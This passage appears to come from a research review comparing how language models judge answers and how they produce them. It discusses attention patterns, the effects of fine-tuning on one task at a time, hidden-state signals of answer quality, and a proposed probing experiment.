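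The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and they barely attended to the proposed answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but a model that hardly uses the passage when judging will have trouble detecting that an answer contradicts it.

Bandyopadhyay also fine-tuned the models on one task at a time. Training on answering made them accept too many answers, and training on judging made them worse at answering. Chen and colleagues found the opposite of the second result in mathematics, where training on judging may also have given the model practice at solving. Bandyopadhyay's task, finding an answer in a passage, takes far less reasoning than mathematics, so the results may not apply to long chains of reasoning.

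Judging may therefore depend partly on access to information the solver already has. This would explain why Lin and colleagues' judges relied more on their own answers when they saw them in the prompt, and why training Yang and colleagues' one-token score improved judging far more than solving. It also fits *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found rich information about answer quality in the hidden states of small models that are weak at writing answers.

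Better access to its hidden states can't help a model catch an error that leaves no trace in them, such as a misreading it makes every time. To find out how much of judging depends on this access, researchers could train probes on the model's hidden states before and after it learns to give verdicts. If the verdicts improved but the probes got no better at telling correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem, the training would have taught the model to report a signal it already had.
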